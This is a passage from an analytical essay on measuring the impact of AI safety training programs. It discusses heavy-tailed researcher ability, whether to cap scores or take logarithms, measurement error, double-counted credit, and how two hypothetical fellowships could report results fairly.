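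This calculation accounts for exceptional researchers through average ability. The Center notes that once researchers have publication records, their ability might reasonably seem to vary by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody can be nearly so confident beforehand. For most of the student programs, the Center assumes that average ability is between 0.9 and 1.1 times that of the machine learning research community.

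Using an average in a forecast is sensible only if the average includes the rare cases. Suppose 99 students in 100 have an ability of 0.9 and the last has an ability of 100. The mean is about 1.9, but someone who pictured a typical student would enter 0.9. The estimate would then omit the outlier, even though the formula has no cap.

The Center's comparisons also depend on how far it lets ability vary. It estimates that a student group produces 140 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, compared with 170 for directly funding a talented scientist for a year. It assumes that the scientist has ten times the average ability. Capping ability at eight times the average would lower the estimate for direct funding to 136, slightly below the student group's.

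The cap is effectively zero for people outside research. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that its metric assigns no value to the work of politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, so a program that trained an exceptional policymaker would get no credit for doing so.

The assessment of AI Safety Camp uses a threshold instead. Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 former participants and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. They removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Their middle estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000.

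The assessment counts each of these eight people as one researcher, although it identifies one of them, a researcher at the AI research group EleutherAI, as the one who seemed to have had the most impact. If one of the eight were worth 50 typical researchers, the eight together would be worth 57. A cost of $30,000 per person would then be about $4,200 for the equivalent of one typical researcher.

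Holton and Yagudin give two reasons for counting researchers. The first is that judging the quality of safety research is very difficult, which is a good reason to be cautious. The second is that a field can add researchers without limit, while each researcher's hours and productivity have a maximum. The second reason is weaker, because if the maximum were 100 times the average, one person could still matter as much as 100 average researchers.

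When readers asked how the camp compared with other programs, Holton first estimated that it produced 333 quality-adjusted years per $1 million, about the same as the Center's figure of 340 for undergraduate research stipends. After a commenter pointed out that the estimate ignored the lower weight for engineers and the discount for delay, Holton revised it to about 75, little more than half the figure for the student group. The estimate fell by more than three quarters without any new information about the camp's participants.

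### Using a cap or logarithm to estimate better

Measurement error is a good reason to distrust an estimate of 200 units, but an evaluator can adjust for it and still use the plain mean. Suppose true impact across both programs is lognormal with a median of 1 and a sigma of 1.5, and errors multiply or divide the true value. The evaluator can move the logarithms of the estimates toward the average, much as Smith and Winkler recommend, then convert the results back to expected units.

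| | Typical error of 1.6 times | Typical error of 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of someone estimated at 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Expected impact of someone estimated at 5 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Expected impact of someone estimated at 200 | 132 | 25 |
| Adjusted mean of Program A | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Adjusted mean of Program B | 4.8 | 3.9 |

A stays ahead if the estimates are fairly accurate, but B overtakes it if they are very poor, even though every unit still counts equally. The larger error is realistic, since 80,000 Hours' range for its top case implies a typical error of nearly a factor of six. The evaluator can defend this result with evidence about the size of the errors, whereas a cap of 50 or 100 is usually chosen for convenience.

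Logarithms also help when cohorts are small. If impact is lognormal with a sigma of 2, the plain mean of a cohort of 20 is nearly useless, because its standard error is about 1.6 times the true mean. The geometric mean is typically off by a factor of only about 1.6.

An evaluator can use this precision to estimate the plain mean by calculating e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. The estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and it depends on the tail being lognormal, which a sample of 20 people is too small to confirm. But the geometric mean alone leaves out the spread, which is the only difference between two programs with the same median.

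A cap also makes the average steadier from one cohort to the next, because each star moves it less. But 36 percent of A's cohorts contain no star, so a cap leaves their averages unchanged. Pooling several cohorts makes it more likely that the sample includes a star.

Double-counting shared credit causes the largest errors for the most successful people. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its top cases also needed help from others, and a MATS team member noted that several of the camp's participants later went through MATS. Suppose a researcher worth 200 units needed both programs. Each program can truthfully claim all 200 units, so adding their claims gives 400, which is 200 too many. Double-counting an ordinary fellow worth 1 unit adds only 1 extra unit.

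The Shapley value, a method from game theory, credits each program with the average amount it adds across every order in which the programs could have joined. Here it gives each program 100 units. A cap of 100 would give the same result in this case, but it would also halve a program's credit for a star it had trained alone.

### Using a cap or logarithm to say what matters

Any diminishing returns to research depend on a field's total output, so they don't justify limiting how much each person can count. Some people would cap impact because of diminishing returns even if they could measure it perfectly. A field may need its first good method for detecting deception in AI systems much more than its fifth, but the fifth is just as useful if the same person invented the first four.

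It matters a great deal whether we take logarithms before or after adding up fellows' output. Averaging the logarithms of individual fellows' output and converting back to units gives 1.3 for A and 5 for B. Now suppose a funder cares about the logarithm of a cohort's total output, and each of A's fellows again has a one-in-20 chance of being a star. A's cohorts vary widely, and more than a third produce only 20 units. Even so, the funder values a cohort from A as much as a guaranteed 114 units, compared with 100 for B. The funder therefore slightly prefers A, despite disliking risk and having strongly diminishing returns.

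Economists often use logarithms for income, since an extra $1,000 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. That reasoning would suit a program meant to improve its fellows' own lives. Useful safety research mainly benefits other people, so it is no less valuable when the researcher has already produced a lot.

A cap or threshold sometimes matches what a funder wants. If an organization needs 20 competent engineers, one brilliant engineer can't fill all 20 jobs, so it makes sense to count the people who meet the standard. A cap may also suit a measure such as citations, if very large counts mostly reflect fame. 80,000 Hours gave a related warning that adding up its dollar estimates across many cases can mislead, because the value of additional money changes as a community gets richer.

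Capping has a serious drawback for a program meant to find outliers. With a cap of 50, Program A gets the same score whether its star produces 50 units or 5,000. A manager trying to maximize that score would have no reason to help a fellow go from 50 units to 5,000, and would do better to raise a few ordinary fellows from 1 unit to 5. Capping benefits but not harms would also skew the score, since one fellow who did 200 units of harm would cancel out four who each did 200 units of good.

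### What a fair comparison would report

80,000 Hours eventually stopped relying on a single total. 80,000 Hours (2020) listed 188 plan changes that met fixed criteria and, separately, a net 11 new "top plan changes", which it had investigated in more depth (it added 12 cases and removed an older one that no longer qualified). Readers can see both how many people the organization helped and how many large successes it claims, without having to accept its view of how to weight one against the other.

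Two fellowships could do the same by agreeing on a unit of impact and a follow-up period before seeing any results, subtracting what fellows would have achieved anyway, and calculating costs the same way. Outside reviewers would check the few cases that affect the totals most. Each program would also state how many cohorts it had pooled and how many alumni it couldn't trace, since A's mean falls from 10.95 to 1 if its star is missing from the data.

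The main figure would be the plain mean, adjusted for measurement error and given with a range. Next to it, each program would show its median and its mean without its most successful fellow. Both are 1 for A and 5 for B, so readers can see that the case for A depends on one person.

The programs could also report the cap at which their ranking changes, so that nobody has to choose a cap in advance. For A and B, that cap is 81 units. Anyone who doubts that A is better can then examine its star's work and judge whether it is worth more than 81 units.
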